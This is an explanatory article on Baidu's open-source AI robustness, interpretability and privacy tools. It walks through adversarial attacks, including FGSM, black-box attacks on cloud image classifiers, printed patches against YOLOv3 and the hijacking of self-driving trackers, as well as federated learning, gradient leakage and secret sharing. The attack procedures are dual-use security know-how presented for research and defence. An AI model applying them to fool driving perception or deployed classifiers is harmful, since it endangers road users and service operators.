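# Baidu's open-source tools for AI robustness, interpretability and privacy

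## The problems the tools address and the Baidu teams behind them

Baidu, the Chinese company best known for its search engine, released several open-source libraries from 2018 onwards that address weaknesses in AI models, and four of them matter most. AdvBox generates altered inputs that make a model give wrong answers, so engineers can measure how easily this happens. PaddleFL lets several organisations train one model together without pooling their raw data. PaddleSleeve tests whether disturbed inputs cause a model to make errors and whether the model leaks its training data, and it supplies some defences against both. InterpretDL computes explanations of how a model has used an input or its training set.

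- 2018, AdvBox. The code repository of Baidu's *Advbox Family* (2018) dates from 8 August, though Goodman, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Advbox*, the later paper on the toolbox, give March 2018.
- 2019, PaddleFL. The developers of PaddlePaddle, Baidu's deep learning framework, announced it in the notes to their version 1.6.0, and the documentation, PaddlePaddle's *PaddleFL* (2019), carries a 2019 copyright.
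- 2021, PaddleSleeve. The repository of PaddlePaddle's *PaddleSleeve* (2021) dates from 10 May, and by 22 June it appeared on the PaddlePaddle page at GitHub, the code-hosting site.
- 2022, InterpretDL. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *InterpretDL*, described the toolkit in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in June. The software is at least a year older: it was on the same GitHub page in June 2021, and Li (2021), in *Interpretable Deep Learning*, presented it at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference.

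### How a network classifies an image

A computer represents an image as a long list of numbers. YOLOv3, an object detector (a model that draws a labelled box around each object in a picture), takes in 416 by 416 pixels with three colour values each, or 519,168 numbers. A neural network processes such a list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. In a plain image classifier, the last layer produces a score for each class, such as "cat", "bus" or "stop sign", and the class with the highest score is the model's answer. YOLOv3 has 147 layers and 62 million parameters, according to *Perception Deception*, the slides of a talk by Baidu security researchers Zhong, Jia and colleagues.

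Training sets the network's 62 million weights automatically. The software runs the network on an image whose label is known and computes the loss, a number that is large when the answer is badly wrong. It then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight rose a little. The software moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over many images. It can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient for the pixels instead, which gives the effect of each pixel on the loss. Many methods for attacking neural networks, and many for explaining them, start from this pixel gradient.

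A network that scores well on test images can still have serious faults. Tiny changes to an input can flip its answer. Its weights and outputs can reveal records from its training data. Its parameters, which can number 62 million, also don't explain its answers in a way that a person could check.

### Adversarial examples

Goodman and colleagues credit Christian Szegedy's group with the first images built to fool a network by small changes, in 2013. Researchers call such images adversarial examples. In the formal definition, F is a trained classifier, O is an image that F labels correctly, and ADV is an altered copy of O. ADV is an adversarial example if

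F(ADV) ≠ F(O) and D(ADV, O) < ε

where D measures the distance between the two images and ε (epsilon) is a threshold that the tester chooses. The threshold does real work here. Without it, one could replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog, and the model would be right to change its answer. What people actually care about is that a human would still give the altered image its old label, and nothing in the formula guarantees that. A small distance is a stand-in for it.

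Zhong and colleagues instead fix the wrong label that the attacker wants and look for the smallest change that produces it. This is a targeted attack, whereas the definition above accepts any wrong answer.

The usual distances come from one family. Take the difference dᵢ between the two images at each position i, raise its size to the power p, add everything up and take the p-th root:

‖d‖ₚ = (Σ |dᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

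With p = 2, this is l₂, the ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, the result approaches l∞ ("l-infinity"), the biggest change to any one value. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so researchers define l₀ directly as the number of pixels (or, in the example below, single colour values) that changed.

A change that is much smaller than another under one of these distances can be much larger under a different one. For example, in a YOLOv3-sized image with colour values from 0 to 1, the two changes could be a faint shift across the whole image and a drastic change to a single value.

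| Distance | Every value shifts by 0.01 | One value shifts by 0.9 | Common baseline attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| l₀ | 519,168 | 1 | JSMA |
| l₂ | about 7.2 | 0.9 | CW |
| l∞ | 0.01 | 0.9 | FGSM, PGD |

The faint shift is ninety times smaller than the single drastic change when measured by l∞, but much larger when measured by l₀ or l₂. A claim that a model is robust therefore means little unless one knows which distance and threshold it uses. The last column lists the attacks that Goodman and colleagues describe as common baselines for each distance. A small distance also does not show that anyone could make the change outside a computer. Zhong and colleagues ask, for example, how an attacker would alter the pixels of the sky or a tree.

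### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest of these attacks to follow is FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, which Goodman and colleagues trace to a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. It needs one gradient calculation and one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, L the loss, and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. Every input value then moves by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss, so the l∞ distance between x and x′ is ε. Zhong and colleagues use the targeted form, in which the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step to reduce that loss.

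For example, a toy model with three inputs and no layers multiplies the inputs by the weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and adds the results. It outputs "class A" if the total is positive and "class B" if it is negative. For the input (1, 1, 1), the total is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the model outputs "class A".

Suppose A is correct. The loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker lowers the score by moving each input against the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.5, the input becomes (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) and the new score is 0.25 − 0.45 + 0.10 = −0.1, which changes the answer to B. The score fell by 0.5, which is ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1). Any ε above 0.4 would have changed the answer.

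A change of 0.5 to an input of 1 is large, but the toy model has only three inputs, and the drop in the score grows with the number of inputs. In a linear model with 519,168 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.01, shifting every input by 0.001 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by about 5.2, even though each shift is far too small to see. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.007. The attack therefore depends much more on the gradient, which makes all the tiny changes push the same way, than on the amount of noise.

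Real networks are not linear, so the gradient at one point may no longer be accurate a short distance away, and a single FGSM step can fail as a result. Iterative attacks such as BIM (the basic iterative method) and PGD (projected gradient descent) take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

### White-box and black-box attacks

To use FGSM, an attacker must be able to compute the gradient, which requires access to the model itself. In *深度学习的安全与隐私* ("Security and Privacy of Deep Learning"), Ying makes the standard distinction between white-box attacks, in which the attacker has access to the model's structure, trained parameters and internal outputs, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send inputs through an interface and read what comes back.

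Without the gradient, an attacker can still alter a few pixels, keep the change if the score for the correct class drops, and repeat, though this takes many queries. The attacker can also run a white-box attack on a similar model in the hope that the result fools the target too. In its first months, Baidu's *AdvBox* toolbox (2018) listed eight white-box attacks and two black-box ones.

The distinction is less sharp than the two names suggest, because services differ in how much information they return. One may return only a label, while another returns a confidence score for every class. *PrivacyRaven Has Left the Nest* (2020), the security company Trail of Bits' introduction to its own testing tool, warns that such extra information makes attacks substantially more effective and advises anyone who deploys a model to give users less of it.

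### Leaks of training data

An attacker may want to obtain the training data rather than cause errors. Owners of data such as medical records or bank transactions may also be unwilling or legally unable to share them.

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with several owners. Each owner computes updates to the model from its own records, and a server combines the updates. Researchers at Google proposed the idea, and the PaddlePaddle developers say they created PaddleFL because raw data is difficult to share between organisations.

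A trained model can reveal information about its training records even if the records themselves are never shared. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a model's behaviour to work out whether a given record was in its training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis.

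Model inversion reconstructs features of the training data from a model's outputs or gradients. According to the survey *Privacy and Security Issues in Deep Learning*, attackers can use it to recover a recognisable image of a victim's face.

According to PaddlePaddle's security statement, private information can leak from a model, its gradients or its outputs. Leaks from gradients are a problem for federated learning because the updates that data owners send to the server are gradients or are derived from them. Developers therefore often combine federated learning with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what any one person's data can reveal, or with secure multi-party computation, which uses cryptography to compute a joint result while keeping the inputs hidden.

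### Outputs without reasons

The toy model needs no special tool to explain its score. Multiplying each weight by its input gives contributions of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, which add up to the score of 0.4. *Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2021), a survey by the group behind InterpretDL, lists linear models with few terms among those that people can understand completely, along with short lists of rules and shallow decision trees. Deep networks, at the other extreme, have millions of parameters. Because their layers are non-linear, the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others, so a fixed table of weights can't explain their output. The survey names driving, healthcare, criminal justice and finance as fields where the difficulty of understanding deep networks undermines trust.

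An attribution method is an algorithm that scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. For an image, the result is usually a heat map over the pixels, and for a sentence, it is usually a score for each word.

Some attribution methods use the gradient with respect to the input, which FGSM also uses. Others cover up parts of the input and see how the output changes, or fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single input. All of these methods produce estimates, and their errors can be hard to notice. A heat map that highlights the dog in a photograph looks convincing whether or not the network relied on the dog. Faithfulness, which Li and colleagues call trustworthiness, is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes.

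Making a model easier to explain can also make it less secure. Trail of Bits lists model explanations and full confidence scores among the extra information that some black-box attacks exploit.

### PaddlePaddle and the teams

PaddlePaddle, short for "parallel distributed deep learning", is software for defining, training and running models, and it competes with PyTorch and TensorFlow. Baidu originally developed it for its own products and made it open source in 2016. In the project's introduction to PaddlePaddle 3.2, Baidu claims more than 23.33 million developers and 760,000 companies as users. The claimed number of developers has grown fast since 2022, when the InterpretDL paper put it at over 4 million.

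These tools rely on gradients and intermediate results from a framework, and code written for one framework does not simply run on another. Li and colleagues say they built InterpretDL partly because most explanation algorithms existed only for PyTorch or TensorFlow, so PaddlePaddle users would have had to switch frameworks to use them. AdvBox, by contrast, supported several frameworks from its first year.

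At least three groups at Baidu produced the four tools. AdvBox came from X-Lab, a research group in the company's security division. The slides by Zhong and colleagues describe a team there led by Tao Wei, Baidu's chief security scientist. The group's other projects were in conventional system security, including a kit for running Rust programs inside the protected memory of Intel processors. Its members were security engineers who had turned to AI, and they treated a model much like any other program an attacker might reach.

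PaddleFL and PaddleSleeve belong to the PaddlePaddle project. PaddlePaddle's *Quick Start* credits PaddleFL to the "Nimitz Team at Baidu". The project's security statement recommends that developers use PaddleSleeve to test and improve a model's security and privacy, but it does not credit a specific team for the tool.

Baidu's Big Data Lab developed InterpretDL. The toolkit's package details list the author as "Baidu-BDL", and Xuhong Li, first author of both the survey and the toolkit paper, researched explainable AI at the lab.

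## AdvBox and X-Lab's attacks on image services and driving perception, 2018 to 2020

### How AdvBox works

AdvBox is a Python library built around three classes, which Goodman and colleagues call model, adversary and attack. The model class connects AdvBox to a framework such as PyTorch or PaddlePaddle, runs the network on an input and returns its predictions and gradients. The adversary class holds the original image, the altered image and, for targeted attacks, the target label, and checks whether the model's prediction has changed. The attack class contains the methods that search for adversarial images. Only the model class depends on the framework, so the same attack code works with every supported framework.

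The 2020 paper lists six attacks. FGSM, BIM and PGD follow the sign of the pixel gradient, in one step or many. JSMA changes only the few pixels that matter most to the answer. DeepFool treats the network as roughly linear around the image and steps towards the nearest boundary between two classes. CW, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for the image x that minimises

‖x − x₀‖² + c · f(x)

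where x₀ is the original image, f(x) is small when the wrong answer wins, and c sets how much a wrong answer is worth relative to a small change.

All six are white-box attacks. For black-box attacks, Goodman and colleagues supplied a command-line tool with version 0.4. By default, it alters five pixels per round for up to 200 rounds and monitors the predictions. In their worked example, it changed the predicted label of a picture of a mug in about 100 seconds.

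AdvBox also has six defences, three of which process the input. Feature squeezing stores colours with fewer levels, so tiny changes tend to be rounded away. Spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with a value computed from its neighbours, and thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, which makes gradients harder to exploit. The other three change the training. Gaussian augmentation adds random noise to the training images, label smoothing trains the network towards less extreme scores, and adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training set. Goodman and colleagues describe adversarial training as the common baseline, but Jamal Atif, a professor at Université Paris-Dauphine, said it had at best brought accuracy under attack back up to 45%, as cited in VentureBeat's coverage of the toolbox.

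Baidu describes AdvBox's attack component as "inspired and based on FoolBox v1", a Python library from the University of Tübingen. Goodman and colleagues compare AdvBox with Foolbox and three other toolkits (CleverHans, IBM's ART and DEEPSEC) in a table of supported features, including frameworks, attacks, defences and detection. They claim that AdvBox has two advantages: it can attack commercial machine learning services, and it includes worked attack scenarios. The table doesn't measure whether AdvBox's version of an attack is faster, succeeds more often or needs smaller changes than the other toolkits' versions.

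### Perceptron

Perceptron, a companion project, tests models against the CW attack and against distortions that can occur without an attacker, such as Gaussian, uniform and pepper noise, blur, brightness changes, rotation and bad weather. Most of these tests increase a disturbance, such as motion blur, until the model gives a wrong answer, and use the size of the disturbance at that point as the score.

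The Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's developers say it improves on several existing toolboxes, including AdvBox, partly because it can give verified bounds. A verified bound on rotation proves that no rotation within a certain range changes the model's answer for a given image. A search that finds no harmful rotation doesn't prove this, because it may have missed one.

Perceptron did not collect scores for many models, which limited its usefulness as a benchmark. The Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Leaderboard* has one plot for salt-and-pepper noise, another for rotation, and the words "Coming Soon". The code repository dates from May 2019 and last received changes in August 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' index page *perceptron-benchmark*.

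### Tests of commercial image services

X-Lab also attacked models that it could reach only over the internet. In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, Goodman and Wei (2019) tested the image classifiers of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. They altered 100 cat photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and counted how often the top label was no longer "cat". X-Lab presented an abstract of closely related work that year at CCSW, a cloud security workshop.

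They first used changes that need no knowledge of machine learning: random noise, rotation by 45 to 180 degrees, and removing colour or keeping only one colour channel. They then blended each photograph O with an unrelated background B, which they call image fusion:

ADV = α · O + (1 − α) · B

When α is 0.2, only a fifth of each pixel's value comes from the cat picture. Goodman and Wei say a person can still recognise the cat, though they did not test this with viewers.

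| Service | Unaltered cats labelled correctly | Escape rate, simple changes | Escape rate, image fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99 of 100 | 54% | 98% |
| Google | 97 of 100 | 98% | 98% |
| Microsoft | 58 of 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Clarifai | 97 of 100 | 98% | 98% |

Microsoft's service already failed on 42 of the 100 unaltered cat images, so the attacks can account for at most 58 failures, a correction the study does not make. The altered images differ greatly from the originals by any of the usual distance measures, and they count as adversarial only because a person would still call them cats. They are better evidence of fragility under ordinary distortion than of weakness to hidden changes. Goodman and Wei guess that Amazon did better on the simple changes because it cleaned up images before classifying them.

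The researchers could not retrain the commercial models, so they tested defences on their own network, which distinguished cats from three kinds of fish. They added rotated and grey images to the training set and filtered noise out of the inputs. Accuracy rose from 50% to 95% under salt-and-pepper noise, from 60% to 80% under Gaussian noise and from 40% to 80% under the colour changes. Against image fusion, it rose from 25%, which is what guessing would achieve with four equally common classes, to 40%.

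A second attack used much subtler changes. Earlier black-box methods could need over 100,000 queries for one image, which is slow and expensive. Goodman (2020), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, reduced this to two by training a substitute model. The attacker has the service label the images and uses those labels to retrain the last layer of the public network ResNet-152. The attacker then runs a white-box attack on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the real service.

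To make the changes carry over, Goodman added a second term to the loss:

L = class loss + β · ‖Lₙ(ADV) − Lₙ(O)‖₂

Lₙ is the output of the substitute's last convolutional layer, which represents features such as eyes and noses. The class loss pushes the substitute towards a wrong label, and the second term pushes the layer's output away from its output for the original image. Goodman assumed that commercial services build on the same public networks, so an image that distorted these features in one would also distort them in the others.

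The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on the same four services and the same 100 cat images. Both the success rate and the damage to the image rose with the step size. Goodman accepts any image above 20 decibels on a standard quality measure, which is lenient because 20 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 25 on a colour scale from 0 to 255. *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (Hao, 2020), the slides of a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, reports that a rival method that attacks several public networks at once succeeded less than 50% of the time on Amazon, Google and Clarifai. Hao attributes this to the resizing and cropping that services apply before classification.

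Goodman recommends adversarial training, JPEG compression and random alterations to each incoming image, but did not test any of them against the new attack. JPEG compression can undo small changes but not larger ones. Hao also recommends a separate classifier to screen inputs for tampering, and routine robustness tests during development. The defence results in the talk cover only noise, rotation and colour changes, so they don't show that a service could stop the substitute attack.

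### Faces and T-shirts

Two demonstrations in the AdvBox paper drew attention but produced little data. In one, Goodman and colleagues used full access to FaceNet, a widely used face recognition model, to alter a photograph so that the model identified the person as Michael Jordan. They show one example and give no success rate.

The other was the "Stealth T-shirt", which they showed at the DEF CON China hacker conference in 2019. Its printed pattern stopped an open-source detector from drawing a box around the wearer. They write that the pattern was smaller than in earlier work and worked better despite folds and turns, but their evidence is a set of screenshots. *Hack Object Detector is just Like Training Neural Networks*, by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, describes related stickers made with more than 1,200 images of people. In their physical test, they showed and covered a sticker while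 watching the detector's confidence, but they too report no success rate. Neither demonstration shows how often a wearer would escape detection across different cameras, distances and lighting.

### Printed patches against YOLOv3

X-Lab's driving work began with a similar problem, how to put an adversarial change into the physical world. Xu (2018) presented an early version, *Magic Tricks for Self-driving Cars*, at DEF CON in August after an internship at the lab. Zhong and colleagues gave a fuller talk at Black Hat Europe that year. They attacked YOLOv3 on its own, and said at the start that they had not targeted any commercial driving system and would not comment on weaknesses in existing ones.

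YOLOv3 predicts 10,647 boxes for every image. It scores each box for whether it contains any object and for each of 80 classes, then keeps only the boxes with high confidence. An attacker can therefore raise the scores to make YOLOv3 detect an object that is not there, or lower them to make it miss a real one. Zhong and colleagues tried both with a printed patch, which limited the change to a surface that someone could physically alter.

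A printed patch is harder to make work than a digital one because printers can't reproduce every colour, cameras distort the printed colours, and the patch looks different from each distance and angle. The researchers limited the patch to printable colours and optimised it over many random changes of perspective so that it didn't depend on one exact view. Their solution to changing light was to "get a stable environment", but the light on a real road isn't stable.

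They concluded that physical attacks on detectors are possible "with careful setup" by someone with full access to the model. The slides contain no success rate.

### Hijacking a tracker

In a self-driving car, a detector draws boxes around objects in each video frame, and a second program performs multiple object tracking, linking the boxes across frames into a path for each object. The planning software uses those paths to predict where the objects are going. In *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2020) asked whether an attack on the detector still works after tracking.

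When Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) released the first version of their paper, four of the six authors were at X-Lab and the other two were at the University of California, Irvine. When the paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, only Zhong still listed X-Lab as an affiliation.

Trackers tolerate detection errors by design. At 30 frames per second, a recommended setting starts a new track only after six frames of detections and drops an old one only after 60 frames without a match. An attack that merely hides a car therefore has to work for two seconds without a miss. Jia and colleagues put the necessary success rate above 98%. If frames are independent, a patch that works on 98% of them gets through 60 in a row only about 30% of the time:

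0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30

To have an even chance of succeeding, an attack would need to work about 98.9% of the time on each frame. This assumes that frames are independent, which probably understates the attacker's chances, since a patch that works from one angle will usually work from nearly the same angle a thirtieth of a second later. Still, the best road test that Jia and colleagues cite reached 72%.

Their alternative, tracker hijacking, exploits the way a tracker estimates motion. A Kalman filter, a standard method for following a moving object through noisy measurements, estimates each object's position and velocity and predicts where its box will be in the next frame. The tracker matches that prediction to the detected box that overlaps it most, and the filter uses the gap between the two to correct both estimates.

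The attack removes the car's real bounding box and adds a similar one slightly to the side. The false box overlaps the predicted position enough that the tracker matches it to the same car. The filter then treats the displacement as movement and adjusts its estimate of the car's velocity.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a stationary box is 50 pixels wide. The filter adds half of any gap to the position and 0.3 of it to the velocity. The tracker requires an overlap of at least 0.3, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The attacker places each false box 10 pixels to the right of the prediction.

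| Attacked frame | Corrected position | Velocity per frame | Next prediction | Its overlap with the real box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 13 | 6 | 19 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 24 | 9 | 33 | 0.20 |

If the attack stops after one or two frames, the car's real box still overlaps the tracker's prediction, so the tracker recovers. After three frames, the two no longer overlap. The old track drifts away at 9 pixels per frame until it expires, and the real car has no track until the detector has found it in enough new frames.

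Jia and colleagues describe two ways this could cause an accident. A parked car's track could swing into the road and stay there for up to two seconds, which might cause an emergency stop. Or the track of a car ahead could move aside, leaving the real car untracked for about 0.2 seconds. They didn't run a driving simulation, so it is unclear whether 0.2 seconds is long enough to cause a crash.

The researchers drew 100 random clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of driving videos, and picked 20 of them by hand, ten for each scenario. They used YOLOv3 as the detector. The hijack needed two to three attacked frames on average and succeeded nearly 100% of the time with three. With one attacked frame, it succeeded 30% or 50% of the time, depending on the filter's measurement-noise setting. For comparison, they reproduced the hiding attack from the Black Hat talk, which succeeded at most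 about 25% of the time unless it fooled the detector for the tracker's full waiting period.

Twenty hand-picked clips are a small sample, and the researchers altered recorded video rather than filming a printed patch. They also had full knowledge of the detector and the tracker, which matched boxes by overlap alone and ignored the objects' appearance. Jia and colleagues note that Baidu's driving platform, Apollo, uses the same kind of matching, but they attacked their own reconstruction of such a system, not Apollo itself. They propose no defence, but they ask other researchers to judge attacks and defences by their effect on tracking, not just detection. The experiment supports that request well even if the 100% figure turns out to be too high.

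### Later evidence on trackers and detectors

The figure reported for the hijacking attack was too high for other conditions. In *F&F Attack*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues ran the attack on three other trackers and two sets of pedestrian videos, MOT17 and the more crowded MOT20. They measured how often a tracked person's identity changed just after the attack.

| Tracker | Attacked frames | Hiding alone, MOT17 / MOT20 | Hijacking, MOT17 / MOT20 |
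|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 3 | 3.5% / 0.4% | 68% / 58% |
| SORT | 3 | 4.0% / 0.8% | 68% / 59% |
| CenterTrack | 1 | 1.1% / 0.6% | 25% / 37% |

The attack had to cause tracking errors for everyone in the picture at once, which is harder than shifting the apparent position of one chosen car. CenterTrack also has no Kalman filter to exploit. Even so, the results supported Jia and colleagues' main finding that hiding objects for a few frames has almost no effect, while displacing them often works.

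Zhou and colleagues' own attack, which surrounds each person with several false boxes, succeeded 74% to 89% of the time. Smoothing the image or using an adversarially trained detector made it less successful. After they adapted the attack to each defence, it worked 76% of the time against smoothing and 82% against the adversarially trained detector, in the latter case by allowing much larger changes to the image. They expect trackers that also compare appearance to resist the attack better. These tests, too, used only digital video.

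Detectors themselves are still easy to fool. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, made a patch for each of 11 current models and placed it digitally on images of people. They counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch, so the results exclude failures caused by covering part of the body. The attack defeated YOLO11s in 78.3% of cases and YOLO26s in 65.3%, but YOLO-World in only 18.2%. Against five compact vision-language models, which locate objects in response to a written request, it succeeded in 9.2% to 57.7% of cases.

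They also included photographs of people in adversarial T-shirts that other researchers had designed to fool older detectors, but the shirts had no effect on the new models. A pattern can therefore stop working on newer models, though an attacker with full access to one of them can usually make another.

Some of the newer models also misplace boxes, the kind of error that tracker hijacking depends on. On street images, the patch defeated the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B in 39.7% of cases, and nearly all of those failures were misplaced boxes rather than missing ones. Liang and colleagues did not connect the models to a tracker.

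Defences have improved but are still not general. In tests of driving detectors, *AdROD* (2026) found that adversarial training works against attacks similar to those used in training but is less effective when the patch or the target changes. Filters that detect busy textures also did worse against smooth patches.

### Upkeep

AdvBox has had little maintenance since this research. The last push to its repository was on 15 February 2023, by which time it had 351 commits (saved sets of changes), 300 of them from one account. Of the 63 proposed changes, 36 came from a program that automatically suggests newer versions of other software. The installation file still specifies TensorFlow 1.10, released in 2018, so running the toolbox today means recreating an old software environment or updating the code.

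It is unclear how much Baidu relied on AdvBox. In the Chinese instructions for version 0.4, Goodman and colleagues wrote that the company used it on a large scale, but they did not name a product or describe a fault that AdvBox had found. The current English introduction omits the statement.

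## PaddleFL and PaddleSleeve: protecting training data and testing for leaks, from 2019

### Rows and columns

In horizontal federated learning, the organisations training a model together hold the same kinds of information about different people. For example, two hospitals might each record the age, blood pressure and diagnosis of their own patients, so each in effect adds rows to one large table. In vertical federated learning, the organisations hold different information about the same people, so each in effect adds columns. A bank might know which customers failed to repay a loan, while an online shop knows what those customers bought.

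Vertical training is harder than training across hospitals, where each hospital can train a whole model on its own patients and share only the result. The shop can't train a model of loan repayment by itself because it doesn't know who repaid, and the bank can't see the shop's columns. The shop and the bank also have to find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists.

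PaddleFL has two parts. Data Parallel trains models on horizontally divided data with standard methods such as federated averaging. PFM (short for "Federated Learning with MPC") uses secure multi-party computation and can work with data divided horizontally or vertically. According to PaddlePaddle's release notes, PaddleFL added PFM in version 1.0, in May 2020.

### Federated averaging

To use Data Parallel, a developer supplies an ordinary PaddlePaddle model, a training strategy and a list of machines. PaddleFL turns these into one job for a central server and one for each organisation. In each round of federated averaging, the server sends out the current weights and each organisation trains the model on its own records. The server then averages the returned weights, with those from larger data sets counting for more.

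Suppose one site has 100 records and another has 300. After local training, a particular weight is 0.2 at the smaller site and 0.6 at the larger one. The server computes

(100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.6) / (100 + 300) = 200 / 400 = 0.5

A plain average would give 0.4, and each record at the smaller site would have three times the influence of one at the larger site. The server does the same for every other weight and starts the next round.

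If each site takes a single training step on all its records, the weighted average exactly matches the result of one step on the pooled data. In practice, sites take many steps per round to reduce communication, and their models drift apart. The drift is worse when the sites' records differ a lot, as between a children's hospital and a general one.

### What the updates reveal

The main objection to plain federated learning is that the updates can reveal the training data. For example, if a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and its loss is half the squared error, then for a single record, the gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by the matching input, and the gradient for b is the error. If a patient's two values are 3 and 5 and the error is 2, the gradients are 6, 10 and 2. Anyone who sees these gradients can divide the first two by the third to recover the patient's values.

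A server that has the learning rate can compute these gradients from the change in the weights after one step. In this simple model, an update based on many records reveals only a weighted mixture of them. With a deep network, an attacker has to search for inputs that would have produced the observed gradient. Using many records or a deep network makes the attack harder, but it may still be possible even when the raw data stays with its owner.

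One of Data Parallel's two remedies is DP-SGD, or differentially private stochastic gradient descent. The standard method computes a gradient for each record, shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, sums the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). One record can then shift the total by at most 1, and the noise hides a shift of that size.

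Differential privacy states the guarantee formally. Let M be the training procedure and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ by one record. For every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

When ε is small, training is almost equally likely to produce a given result with or without any one person's record. (This ε is unrelated to the threshold for adversarial examples.) The term δ is a small allowance for cases where the bound fails.

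The guarantee reduces accuracy. A low C distorts the gradients, while a high C requires more noise. Finding a good value can take several training runs, and each run takes time and gives up some privacy. *Model Security and Privacy*, part of the documentation for the competing framework MindSpore, warns that strong noise greatly affects accuracy. PaddleFL's developers have not published how much accuracy their version loses at a given ε.

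The other remedy, secure aggregation, hides each site's update from the server but leaves the total unchanged. In the example above, the sites would normally contribute 100 × 0.2 = 20 and 300 × 0.6 = 180. Suppose they privately agree on the random number 57, which the smaller site adds and the larger one subtracts. The server receives 77 and 123, which still add to 200. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large number, so a masked value reveals nothing about the original.

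Secure aggregation loses no accuracy but needs more rounds of communication, according to MindSpore's *Pairwise encryption training*. It also protects less when there are only two sites. The smaller site knows its own contribution of 20 and learns the shared weight of 0.5. If it also knows that the sites have 400 records in total, it can multiply 0.5 by 400 to get 200, then subtract its own 20 to recover the larger site's update.

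### Computing on secret shares

PFM keeps both the data and the model hidden during training. PaddleFL's documentation describes three roles for participants. Input parties own the data, split it into shares and distribute them. Computing parties train the model on the shares, and result parties combine the shares of the finished model. One organisation can have several roles, so a bank could both supply data and run a computing server.

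For vertically divided data, PaddleFL first matches records that have the same key, such as a customer number, without revealing the others. Each side still learns which of its records matched, so the bank, for instance, learns which of its customers use the shop.

The owners then split each number into random pieces. With three servers and arithmetic modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits of any total, an owner could split 42 into 17, 58 and 67, because they add up to 142. Another owner could split 30 into 25, 81 and 24, which add up to 130. To add the two secrets, each server adds the shares it has:

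- 17 + 25 = 42
- 58 + 81 = 139, which becomes 39
- 67 + 24 = 91

The results add up to 172, which becomes 72, the sum of 42 and 30. The first result matches one of the secrets only by coincidence. No server learns either secret, because any share is consistent with every secret from 0 to 99. PaddleFL's example program stores shares as 64-bit integers, so its range is far larger.

To multiply two secrets, each server needs more than one share of each. ABY3, the protocol that PaddleFL uses with three computing parties, gives each server two of the three shares of every secret. Two shares still don't reveal the secret, but they let the servers divide up the nine products that make up 42 × 30. *VERTICES* (2023), a paper on a rival method for two data owners, gives the formulas.

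| Server | Shares of 42 | Shares of 30 | Its part of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17, 58 | 25, 81 | 17×25 + 17×81 + 58×25 = 3,252, or 52 |
| B | 58, 67 | 81, 24 | 58×81 + 58×24 + 67×81 = 11,517, or 17 |
| C | 67, 17 | 24, 25 | 67×24 + 67×25 + 17×24 = 3,691, or 91 |

The three parts add up to 160, which becomes 60, matching the last two digits of 42 × 30 = 1,260. Each server adds a random mask to its part and sends the result to a neighbour, so that every server again has two shares. The three masks are chosen to cancel out. Multiplication therefore requires messages between servers, while addition does not. Other functions need different methods. For logistic regression, ABY3 uses a function defined in separate pieces instead of the smooth S-shaped curve that turns a score into a probability.

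In August 2021, version 1.1.2 added PrivC, a protocol with two computing parties. It lets two companies train a model without finding a third to run a server. With a two-way split, however, some of the products combine a share from each side, so neither side can compute them alone. PrivC handles these steps partly through oblivious transfer, in which one party obtains one of several values from the other without revealing which one it took or learning the rest. In PaddleFL, PrivC mainly supports linear regression, logistic regression and basic deep networks. ABY3 also supports convolutional networks, often used for images, and factorisation machines, often used in recommendation systems.

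PaddleFL guarantees this protection only in the semi-honest model, which assumes that the computing parties follow the protocol, although they may study everything they receive. A server that cheats can corrupt the result. If server C added 5 to its part of the product above, the answer would change from 60 to 65, and the basic protocol would not detect the error. Collusion is a more serious risk because any two ABY3 servers together have all three shares, so a company that controlled two could read everyone's data. The protocol also can't detect false records supplied by a data owner.

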